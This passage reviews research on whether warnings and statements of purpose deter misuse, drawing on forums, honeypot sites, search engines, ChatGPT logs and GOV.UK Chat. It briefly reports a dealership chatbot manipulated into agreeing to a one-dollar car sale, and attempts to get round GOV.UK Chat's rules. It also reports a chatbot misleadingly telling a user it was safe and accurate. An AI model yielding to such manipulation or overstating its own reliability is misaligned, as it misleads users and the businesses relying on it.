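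Two recent studies put notices into AI tools for purposes other than deterring misuse. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which was about risks to the users themselves, used a browser extension to add warnings to ChatGPT and Claude. It acknowledges that differences between weeks of the study may reflect changes in what people were doing. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using an AI writing assistant read that a detection tool would score their text. The experiment provided the assistant, so using it was not misuse. The most relevant trials of deterrence come from forums, search engines and pornography sites.

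### Rules at the top of a discussion

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, Matias's software pinned a comment to the top of randomly chosen discussions. The comment listed specific rules, explained the penalties for breaking them and gave the number of moderators. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the comment, so that knowing could not influence which comments they removed.

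Matias's final analysis, published in 2019, covers 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Posting the rules made a newcomer's comment 8 percentage points more likely to comply with them. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%, although many people had expected strict rules to discourage participation.

These two results affect the moderators in opposite ways. In the month before the trial, they had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. With that rate as the baseline, 100 comments without posted rules would correspond to the following numbers.

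| | No posted rules | Posted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' comments | 100 | 170 |
| Share that follow the rules | 48% | 56% |
| Comments that follow the rules | 48 | 95 |
| Comments that break the rules | 52 | 75 |

The mix improves, but the moderators have 44% more bad comments to remove. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have risen.

The trial could not show whether individuals behaved better or whether the rules attracted better-behaved people. It also counted all removed comments together, so it could not distinguish a fall in harassment from a fall in innocent rule-breaking. The rules may have mainly helped people who didn't know them. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Matias (2016) estimated that posting the rules improved compliance by 7.3 points among newcomers and 2.2 points among all commenters. Newcomers wrote about 30% of the comments, so an effect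 confined to them would produce roughly the 2.2-point overall improvement.

The earlier analysis also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, in which a pinned comment reduced newcomers' comments by about 65%. This comment was longer than the other one and explained how students and academics could display their credentials, which may have made other people feel unwelcome. It may also have put off people with off-topic questions. With only 24 sessions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a university's greeting could easily be closer to the long comment than to the short one.

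### Fake websites

Researchers can't ethically offer people illegal material to see who accepts, so Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built honeypots, realistic websites that contain none of the material they advertise. They showed some visitors a warning before the landing page, sent others straight there, and counted how many in each group clicked "enter". Visitors could still click after reading the warning, so these trials measure the effect of the message separately from that of enforcement.

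The clearest figures come from a site that supposedly let people share sexual images. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) randomly assigned 528 people to three groups.

| What visitors saw first | Tried to enter | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 40% |
| Text saying that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear under 18 | 43% | 57% |
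| The same text with an animation | 38% | 62% |

The text stopped 17 of every 60 people who would otherwise have tried to enter, or more than a quarter. The animation's extra five percentage points could easily be due to chance if the groups were about equal in size. Besides making a legal threat, the text directed people to the website of Australia's online safety regulator for more information, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes.

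Two other trials used a site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which is lawful, as a stand-in for a site offering abuse material. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) compared several warnings among 419 people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, in a summary of this research, say that messages about illegality produced the largest reductions, while messages about harm had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable.

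The later trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), involved 474 men aged 18 to 30 and added messages that encouraged visitors to seek anonymous help. These messages turned people away about as well as deterrent ones, so a message doesn't have to be threatening to stop people. This is useful for companies that don't want their assistant to mention the police to customers.

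The visitors did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers. But they gave up little by turning back from one site. The trials didn't follow people afterwards, and some may have gone straight to another site. Someone curious about lawful pornography may also be easier to deter than someone with a settled interest in abuse material.

### The warning chatbot on Pornhub

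In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues studied a warning on Pornhub. From February 2021, users in the UK saw it if they entered a search term associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a simple chatbot with prewritten replies that referred people to Stop It Now.

The evaluation had no random assignment to the warning or the chatbot and no data from before the warning began, so it can't show how much the warning itself changed searches.

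Its most quoted result is that almost 82% of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. Scanlan and colleagues see this as a sign that people stopped. But some people would have searched once and moved on anyway, just as 40% of the image-sharing site's visitors turned back without any warning. The session counts are also hard to interpret, because one session could cover weeks or months of visits and one person could account for several sessions.

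The site switched the chatbot off for about four weeks in July 2023, which allows a better comparison.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The share was lowest when the chatbot was running, but it also fell by 13% between the two months without the chatbot, so other things were changing. The site had rewritten the warning twice in the two months before July 2023. The chatbot may have helped, but a year-to-year comparison with so many changes is weak evidence that it did.

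A small group of 5,637 sessions kept triggering warnings. In the sessions with the most warnings, a larger share of searches were for prohibited material, which suggests that these users had come to the site mainly to find it. We would expect this pattern if warnings deter curious users but not determined ones, but without a comparison group we can't be sure that the curious were deterred.

### From threats to offers of help

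Google changed its warning in February 2025. The old version mostly told people how to report abuse material. The new one put confidential help first and still mentioned the law and the consequences. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, measured how often people searched for abuse material again in the same session, comparing nine countries that received the new version with five that had no such warning. The rate in the nine countries fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the other five (confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

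Google did not choose the countries at random, and the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change. The arrest of a former politician in Denmark also disrupted the comparison for a couple of weeks, because many people there searched for news about the case. The new warning changed the wording, layout and links together, so the result can't show that the offer of help made the difference.

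Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested wording more directly on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. Ahmia blocks searches that contain banned terms and shows a page that links to an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in autumn 2025, Ahmia rotated eight persuasive messages and a neutral one. On seven of those days, it chose the message at random for each blocked search.

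On the random days, 12.2% of the neutral messages led to a click on the help links. All eight persuasive messages had higher rates, from roughly 13% to 20%. The most effective one said that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm that children suffer. Messages about the law or about how easy it is to get help came next, and those about the searcher's own shame and anxiety came last. In an earlier survey, people had rated messages about distress and self-control as the most likely to make someone seek help, so the ratings did not predict well what searchers would click.

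The new messages did not detectably reduce the number of prohibited searches. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall, and people were already seeing a warning before the campaign began. Still, a message can persuade more people to look at a help page without persuading more to stop searching.

The share of people who clicked for help varied enormously between services.

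| Service | Where people saw the offer | Clicks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub (chatbot) | Alongside a warning | About 0.02% of displays |
| Google Search | Above ordinary search results | 0.73% of sessions |
| Ahmia | In place of search results | 15.7% of warnings during the campaign |

The services have different users, and the researchers counted clicks differently, so the table can't be used to rank the messages. But design probably matters. Ahmia left people with little else to click, and even its neutral message did better than the old warning page (12.2% against 8.7%). Ó Ciardha and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to a simpler layout. An AI assistant that refuses a request could similarly make a source of help the most obvious next step.

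### Norms, threats and timing

Which message works seems to depend on the audience. Stating a norm is useful to people who want to belong to a group and don't yet know what it expects, like the newcomers to r/science. The effect of a legal threat depends on whether people think anyone could identify them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that warnings about tracing are less credible on the dark web, where users know that tracing is difficult. An offer of help can only work with people who are at least ambivalent about what they are doing.

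The timing of a warning may matter as much as its content. All the warnings about sexual material appeared after someone had searched or tried to enter a site. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested messages that appeared earlier, as people entered an imitation social media feed. The 4,081 participants were shown one of seven messages, such as a reminder of other people's standards or an appeal to empathy. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts.

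Guidance given while users are writing has worked better. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 97,616 Reddit users who were drafting posts in 33 communities. For a randomly chosen group, Reddit checked each draft against the community's rules and could show a message or block the post until the writer fixed it. These users submitted 13% fewer posts than the control group, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. The feature worked about equally well for newcomers and veterans.

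Some of that effect came from enforcement, because the feature could block posts. It also seems to have worked best on simple mistakes, such as forgetting the question mark that one community requires in every title. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer posts, but the number that human moderators removed did not change significantly. People may have fixed the mistakes a simple rule could detect but not the problems a human would object to.

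No trial tested the same message both on entry and during an attempt, so the advantage of later warnings is not certain. However, later warnings are better targeted. On Pornhub, only about one search in a thousand triggered a warning, so a greeting that threatened every visitor with prosecution would also threaten the many visitors who never make a suspicious search. For the statistics tutor, this suggests a friendly statement of purpose at the start and a specific reminder when a student pastes in what looks like a graded question.

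### What changes in a private chat

Nobody else sees most conversations with an AI assistant. On r/science, the pinned comment told newcomers what the community thought and how many moderators were watching, and other members could see anything they posted. The university could tell students that staff review their conversations with the statistics tutor. This might make the classmate reconsider, but it might also stop the student with the headache from mentioning it.

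The law is also less clear for most misuse of AI than for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal and carries severe stigma in all the countries Umbach and colleagues compared. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might be writing for a charity or planning a fraud. A warning that names a crime could therefore insult many people with ordinary reasons for asking, and the provider would often struggle to know when to show it.

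Visitors to the honeypot websites could only enter or leave, but someone using an assistant can reword a request or offer an innocent explanation for it. If a trial counted only the requests a filter recognises, such evasion would look like deterrence.

Another problem is that a warning may move misuse to a rival service instead of stopping it. Umbach and colleagues note that someone who gives up after a warning looks the same in Google's data as someone who closes the page and continues on the dark web. Some AI users can also run a model on their own computer, where no provider can show them a warning.

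## Logs and incidents from assistants with a declared scope

Logs from working assistants record what people ask for their own reasons, sometimes in millions of conversations. To measure a scope declaration's effect from logs, an analyst has to compare an assistant that declares a narrow scope with one that doesn't, or one assistant before and after its declaration changed. Both comparisons usually involve other differences that could also affect what users ask.

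### What people ask ChatGPT

ChatGPT has no narrow purpose, so its logs offer a rough baseline for assistants with a declared scope. OpenAI's published figures cover a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. A language model sorts the messages by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the files OpenAI released in October 2026.

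| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, whatever the topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Looking things up makes up about another fifth, as Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data*.

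The share of technical requests fell by two-thirds in 27 months. Some programmers may have moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the figures exclude. The mix of ChatGPT users also changed. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages at the start and 30.6% at the end, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. If OpenAI had added "not for programming" to ChatGPT's opening screen in July 2024, the decline would have made the notice look very effective even if it had no effect.

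*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time, found that the overall trends in requests were due to new users arriving. People who started at different times asked for different things, but each person's requests did not change in the same way as the total.

Changes in method can also look like changes in use. OpenAI's first paper on ChatGPT use, from 2025, found that more than 70% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work. For the October 2026 release, the company took a larger sample and recalculated the earlier months. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the non-work share in the new series was 67.8% in September 2026. That is up from 48.4% in July 2024 in the same series, but anyone who joined the old and new series would conclude that the share had started to fall.

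### An assistant sold for office work

Microsoft presents its 365 Copilot as a workplace productivity assistant. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of Copilot chat use is for work and about 10% is personal. It contrasts this with ChatGPT, where OpenAI's 2025 paper put work use at 27%. More recent figures for general-purpose assistants are higher but still far below Copilot's. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework and personal use made up 54% of conversations on Claude's consumer app, which leaves about 46% for work.

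| Assistant | Share related to work |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free plan (September 2026) | About 25% |
| ChatGPT, all individual plans (September 2026) | 32% |
| ChatGPT Go, a low-cost subscription (September 2026) | 42% |
| Claude's consumer app (February 2026) | About 46% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (published May 2026) | 82–89% |

Copilot's narrower purpose probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The share of use that is for work also differs by about 17 percentage points between ChatGPT's free and Go plans, even though both offer much the same chatbot with no stated purpose. That gap probably comes mostly from who chooses to pay.

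Copilot's audience is even more distinctive, because people get it through their employer. It often appears in a panel beside a Word document, and it can draw on the company's emails and meeting transcripts. An employee with a report open has an obvious work request to make, and she may prefer to use her own phone to ask about a rash. OpenAI's figures also exclude business accounts, so they leave out the ChatGPT users who most resemble Copilot's. Microsoft's description of the product may also influence what people ask, but it's impossible to separate its effect from those of the audience and the interface using these logs.

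Personal use, at 10%, is the closest measure of out-of-scope use for this assistant. This is only approximate, since an employer may not mind questions about the train home.

### Sorting requests

To count out-of-scope requests, someone must first decide what kind of request each message is. OpenAI's classifier assigns each message one of 23 topic labels. Other classifiers determine whether the message concerns work and whether the person is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a feeling. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines these categories.

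In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) classify requests by what the user asks the system to do, whatever the subject. They derived 57 request types, such as "explanation request" and "calculation", from 1,193 public chatbot conversations. They grouped these into 14 strategies and then into six broad modes: finding information, processing it, getting guidance or having a task carried out, creating content, socialising, and managing the conversation itself.

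The statistics tutor's greeting sets limits on both subjects (medical advice) and actions (writing a graded assignment). A university would therefore have to label each message by both subject and action. It might classify some invented messages as follows.

| Message | Request type | Apparent subject | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does a confidence interval mean?" | Explanation request | Statistics | Yes |
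| "Work out the interval for question 3" | Calculation | Statistics | Depends on whether question 3 is graded |
| "How many 500 mg tablets can I take?" | Direct fact question | Medicine | No |
| "An adult takes 500 mg tablets. How many keep her under 4,000 mg?" | Calculation | Statistics | No, if she is about to take them |

The second and fourth messages show the limits of any classifier that reads only the text. Shelby and colleagues classify the visible action, not the motive, because people can make the same request for very different reasons. Their categories covered all 1,247 user messages in a test set, but only one researcher labelled them, so it is unclear how often a second person would have chosen the same labels.

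The measured share of ChatGPT use that concerns health depends on the counting method. OpenAI put healthcare at more than 5% of ChatGPT messages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that a panel of Americans agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them. The share was 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support.

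These figures differ partly because they cover different people and partly because one counts messages while the others count conversations. But the Rutgers figures come from the same project, and one is more than twice the other. If a provider changed its counting rule along with its greeting, its measured share of health requests could halve even if users asked the same things.

### Questions about the assistant itself

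People also use some of their messages to find out what they are talking to. For her master's thesis, *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 conversations from 45 chatbot users who didn't work or study in computing. They could talk about anything on a chat page she had built with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| Share of conversations containing | Okada's participants | Sample from Chatbot Arena |
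|---|---|---|
| A question about the chatbot's identity or abilities | 26% | 0% |
| A check that it could do something before asking it to | 22% | 0% |
| A quiz question to which the user knew the answer | 14% | 12% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare language models, and Okada treats its users as experts. She suggests that people without expertise probe more because they struggle to understand what these systems can do. The setting could also explain the difference, since people who visit a site to compare models already know why they came, while Okada's participants had arrived at an unfamiliar page.

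Some of her participants were in effect asking for a scope declaration. One wrote, "What type of questions can i ask you?" and another, "What information do you not cover?" A greeting that answered these questions would probably remove many of them from the log, which would lower the provider's off-topic count if it had included them. In the invented comparison of the two greetings, out-of-scope requests fell from 100 to 60. If 30 of the original 100 had been questions about the tutor itself, the greeting could have produced three-quarters of that drop just by answering them in advance.

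That would save students time, but it wouldn't make their requests safer. Quizzing can be a sensible precaution, because a student who asks the tutor something she already knows, such as the capital of France, is going off topic to check how reliable it is.

The chatbot's replies to such questions can also undermine a notice. Okada's consent form warned people about misinformation and told them to be sceptical. When one participant asked "is it safe?", the chatbot replied that it was, and that its makers had programmed it to give accurate answers. Okada calls this description misleading.

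### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government has published more than most providers about its narrow-purpose assistant, GOV.UK Chat. The assistant answers questions about government services, such as taxes, benefits and visas, using only official guidance. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, tested it in two public pilots and released it to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026 (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

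GOV.UK Chat shows new users three short messages. One states the chatbot's purpose and scope, another encourages people to double-check its answers, and the third explains how the government uses their conversations. A product manager described these messages in a comment on the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a help page, describes the chatbot as an experimental tool for finding answers in GOV.UK's pages.

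The enforcement is much more elaborate. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a language model first classifies each message, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and chooses a type of response. One filter blocks inappropriate questions and another checks the answer before the user sees it. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer. According to the official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, it also rejects messages that appear to contain an email address, phone number or card number.

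In the two pilots, 10,777 people asked 26,508 questions. They made 508 attempts to get round the chatbot's rules, or about 2% of questions if each attempt took one message, and the safeguards stopped all of them. This is good evidence for the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the introduction discouraged misuse, because no comparison group used the chatbot without it.

The Government Digital Service doesn't report what share of questions were out of scope. It reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, half of the 2,670 questions people asked. The other half weren't necessarily out of scope, because the reviewers may have looked at only a sample. Some were probably greetings, which are little evidence that people misunderstood the chatbot's purpose.

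Some out-of-scope requests were reasonable. People wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot can't arrange, and the developers now hope to connect them to the right department. Singapore's government is testing a chatbot that it says does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Users who read such a statement learn a limit of the chatbot and are reminded where else they can go.

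The latest version of the chatbot still left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. During the website pilot, some people phrased in-scope questions too ambiguously for it to answer with confidence, so the developers had it ask for clarification. A clearer greeting might have helped these people less than a follow-up question did.

The way people reached the chatbot also shaped what they asked. According to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the government linked to the first large pilot from selected business pages. Someone who has been reading about company tax will probably ask about company tax, whatever the introduction contains.

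### Getting people to notice the warning

The pilots produced some evidence about how to present a notice. According to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), early versions had a warning about inaccurate answers on the start page, and a later version had it on a separate page. Neither worked well enough, so the designers had the chatbot deliver the warning as a series of timed messages, with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more".

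Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be wrong. This was much higher than in earlier tests, although the researchers had asked the question slightly differently. Before the change, some people had assumed that answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others had thought they would spot any mistakes. Trust in an organisation can therefore make its disclaimer less effective, and the university should expect the same problem if it puts its crest on the statistics tutor.

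This warning was about reliability, so it doesn't show whether people noticed the limits on what they could ask. Scope and reliability can affect each other, though. In an earlier pilot with about 1,000 users, the chatbot's invented answers mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. If declaring the scope leads users to ask fewer such questions, measured accuracy can rise without any improvement in the software.

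### Few requests of any kind

An assistant's logs can show few off-topic requests because people rarely use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their small gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor.

If 1,000 pupils at such a school send a tutor 200 messages in a term, and four are off topic, the school could truthfully report that only 2% of messages were unsuitable and that at least 99.6% of pupils never sent one. Both figures suggest good behaviour, even though most of the pupils may never have opened the tutor. A university should therefore report how many students sent no messages, as well as the mix of messages the others sent.

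### The decline of medical disclaimers

A change in how assistants answer health questions might have provided a natural experiment. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers that explicitly stated the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

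| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline looks real, but its starting point is uncertain because the researchers tested only one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some models also differ greatly from the averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The figures for questions about medical images are less reliable because the paper gives an overall rate of 1.05% for 2025, while its rates for individual models average about 10%.

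Even the 2022 model rarely gave a disclaimer to someone like the student with the headache. It included one in only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 80.7% of answers about mental health. Under the definition used, an answer that told her to consult a doctor but didn't mention the model's own limits would count as having no disclaimer.

Sharma and colleagues sent their questions to the models through programming interfaces, so they did not count notices shown elsewhere on a chatbot's page, such as below the text box. Their study also involved no human users. Pat Pataranutaporn, who led the study of caring and manipulative chatbots, believes that dropping the disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice. "It's increasing the usage," he says in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*.

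The research firm Rock Health surveyed 8,000 American adults in December 2025 and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health questions, up from 16% a year earlier (HLTH, *Rock Health Survey Highlights Surge in AI Health Use*, 2026). But chatbots also became better and more popular over that period, and most disclaimers had already gone by then. To test Pataranutaporn's claim, a provider would have to remove the disclaimers for only some users and compare how many health questions each group then asked.

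### Health and study modes

Some general-purpose assistants now contain areas with a declared purpose. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students through problems, and in January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health. If the label on such an area changes what people ask, the change should be visible in the logs after its launch.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of users' requests before and after the launch of either ChatGPT Health or Microsoft's Copilot Health. Rock Health's survey could serve as a baseline, since it took place before both launches, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. But a survey can't show which requests people would have made anyway. Among respondents who used AI for health, 74% used general-purpose assistants, 5% used chatbots from healthcare providers and 4% used ones from insurers.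 These figures don't show that people avoid assistants with a declared health purpose, because many people may have no access to the specialised ones.

OpenAI's monthly figures cover both launches, but they combine health, tutoring and how-to advice under "practical guidance", so a seasonal fall in homework questions could hide an increase in health questions. In the Rutgers data, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, just before ChatGPT Health launched.

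The Rutgers panel would be a better source because its records run from six months before the announcement of ChatGPT Health to about six months after it, so researchers could compare the same people before and after. They would need to know who had access and when, and whether the shared conversations include those in the health area. They could then see whether people asked new kinds of health question or just asked the same kinds in a different part of the app. The people who chose to use the new area would still differ from those who didn't, so a staggered release in random order would give stronger evidence.

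### Three chatbots that failed

In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, discovered that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT and would write computer code for them. One visitor got it to agree to sell him an SUV for a dollar. The chatbot was obviously meant to help sell cars, but it did little to enforce that limit, and the mismatch was part of the fun. Screenshots spread online and encouraged more people to try. A log from that week would mostly reflect the publicity, so it would be poor evidence of what car buyers ask.

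New York City's MyCity chatbot gave wrong answers to questions within its declared scope. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people that illegal practices were legal, such as taking a share of their workers' tips. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warning that the answers were not legal advice.

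The passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also asked a suitable question. After a death in the family, he asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another.

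The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a prominent disclaimer might have changed the result. But a statement of purpose could hardly have prevented the mistake in either case, because the requests were in scope. The statement might even have made things worse by encouraging people to ask.

### Legal duties to declare

A few laws now push providers to describe an assistant's purpose or limits. Since May 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The same law gives companies a possible defence against some legal claims if they meet certain conditions, including keeping a written policy that states the chatbot's intended purposes, abilities and limitations. Such a policy is more like terms of use than an opening message to users.

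California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that these chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including by referring them to crisis services. The second requirement is a form of enforcement, and it matters because people bring their distress to assistants not designed for it. In the Rutgers data, emotional support made up a fifth of health conversations, or roughly 4% of everything people discussed with ChatGPT.

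From July 2027, California's operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports could show how often people in crisis turn to chatbots that are not crisis services, but a company that gets better at detecting crises will report more referrals even if its users' messages stay the same.
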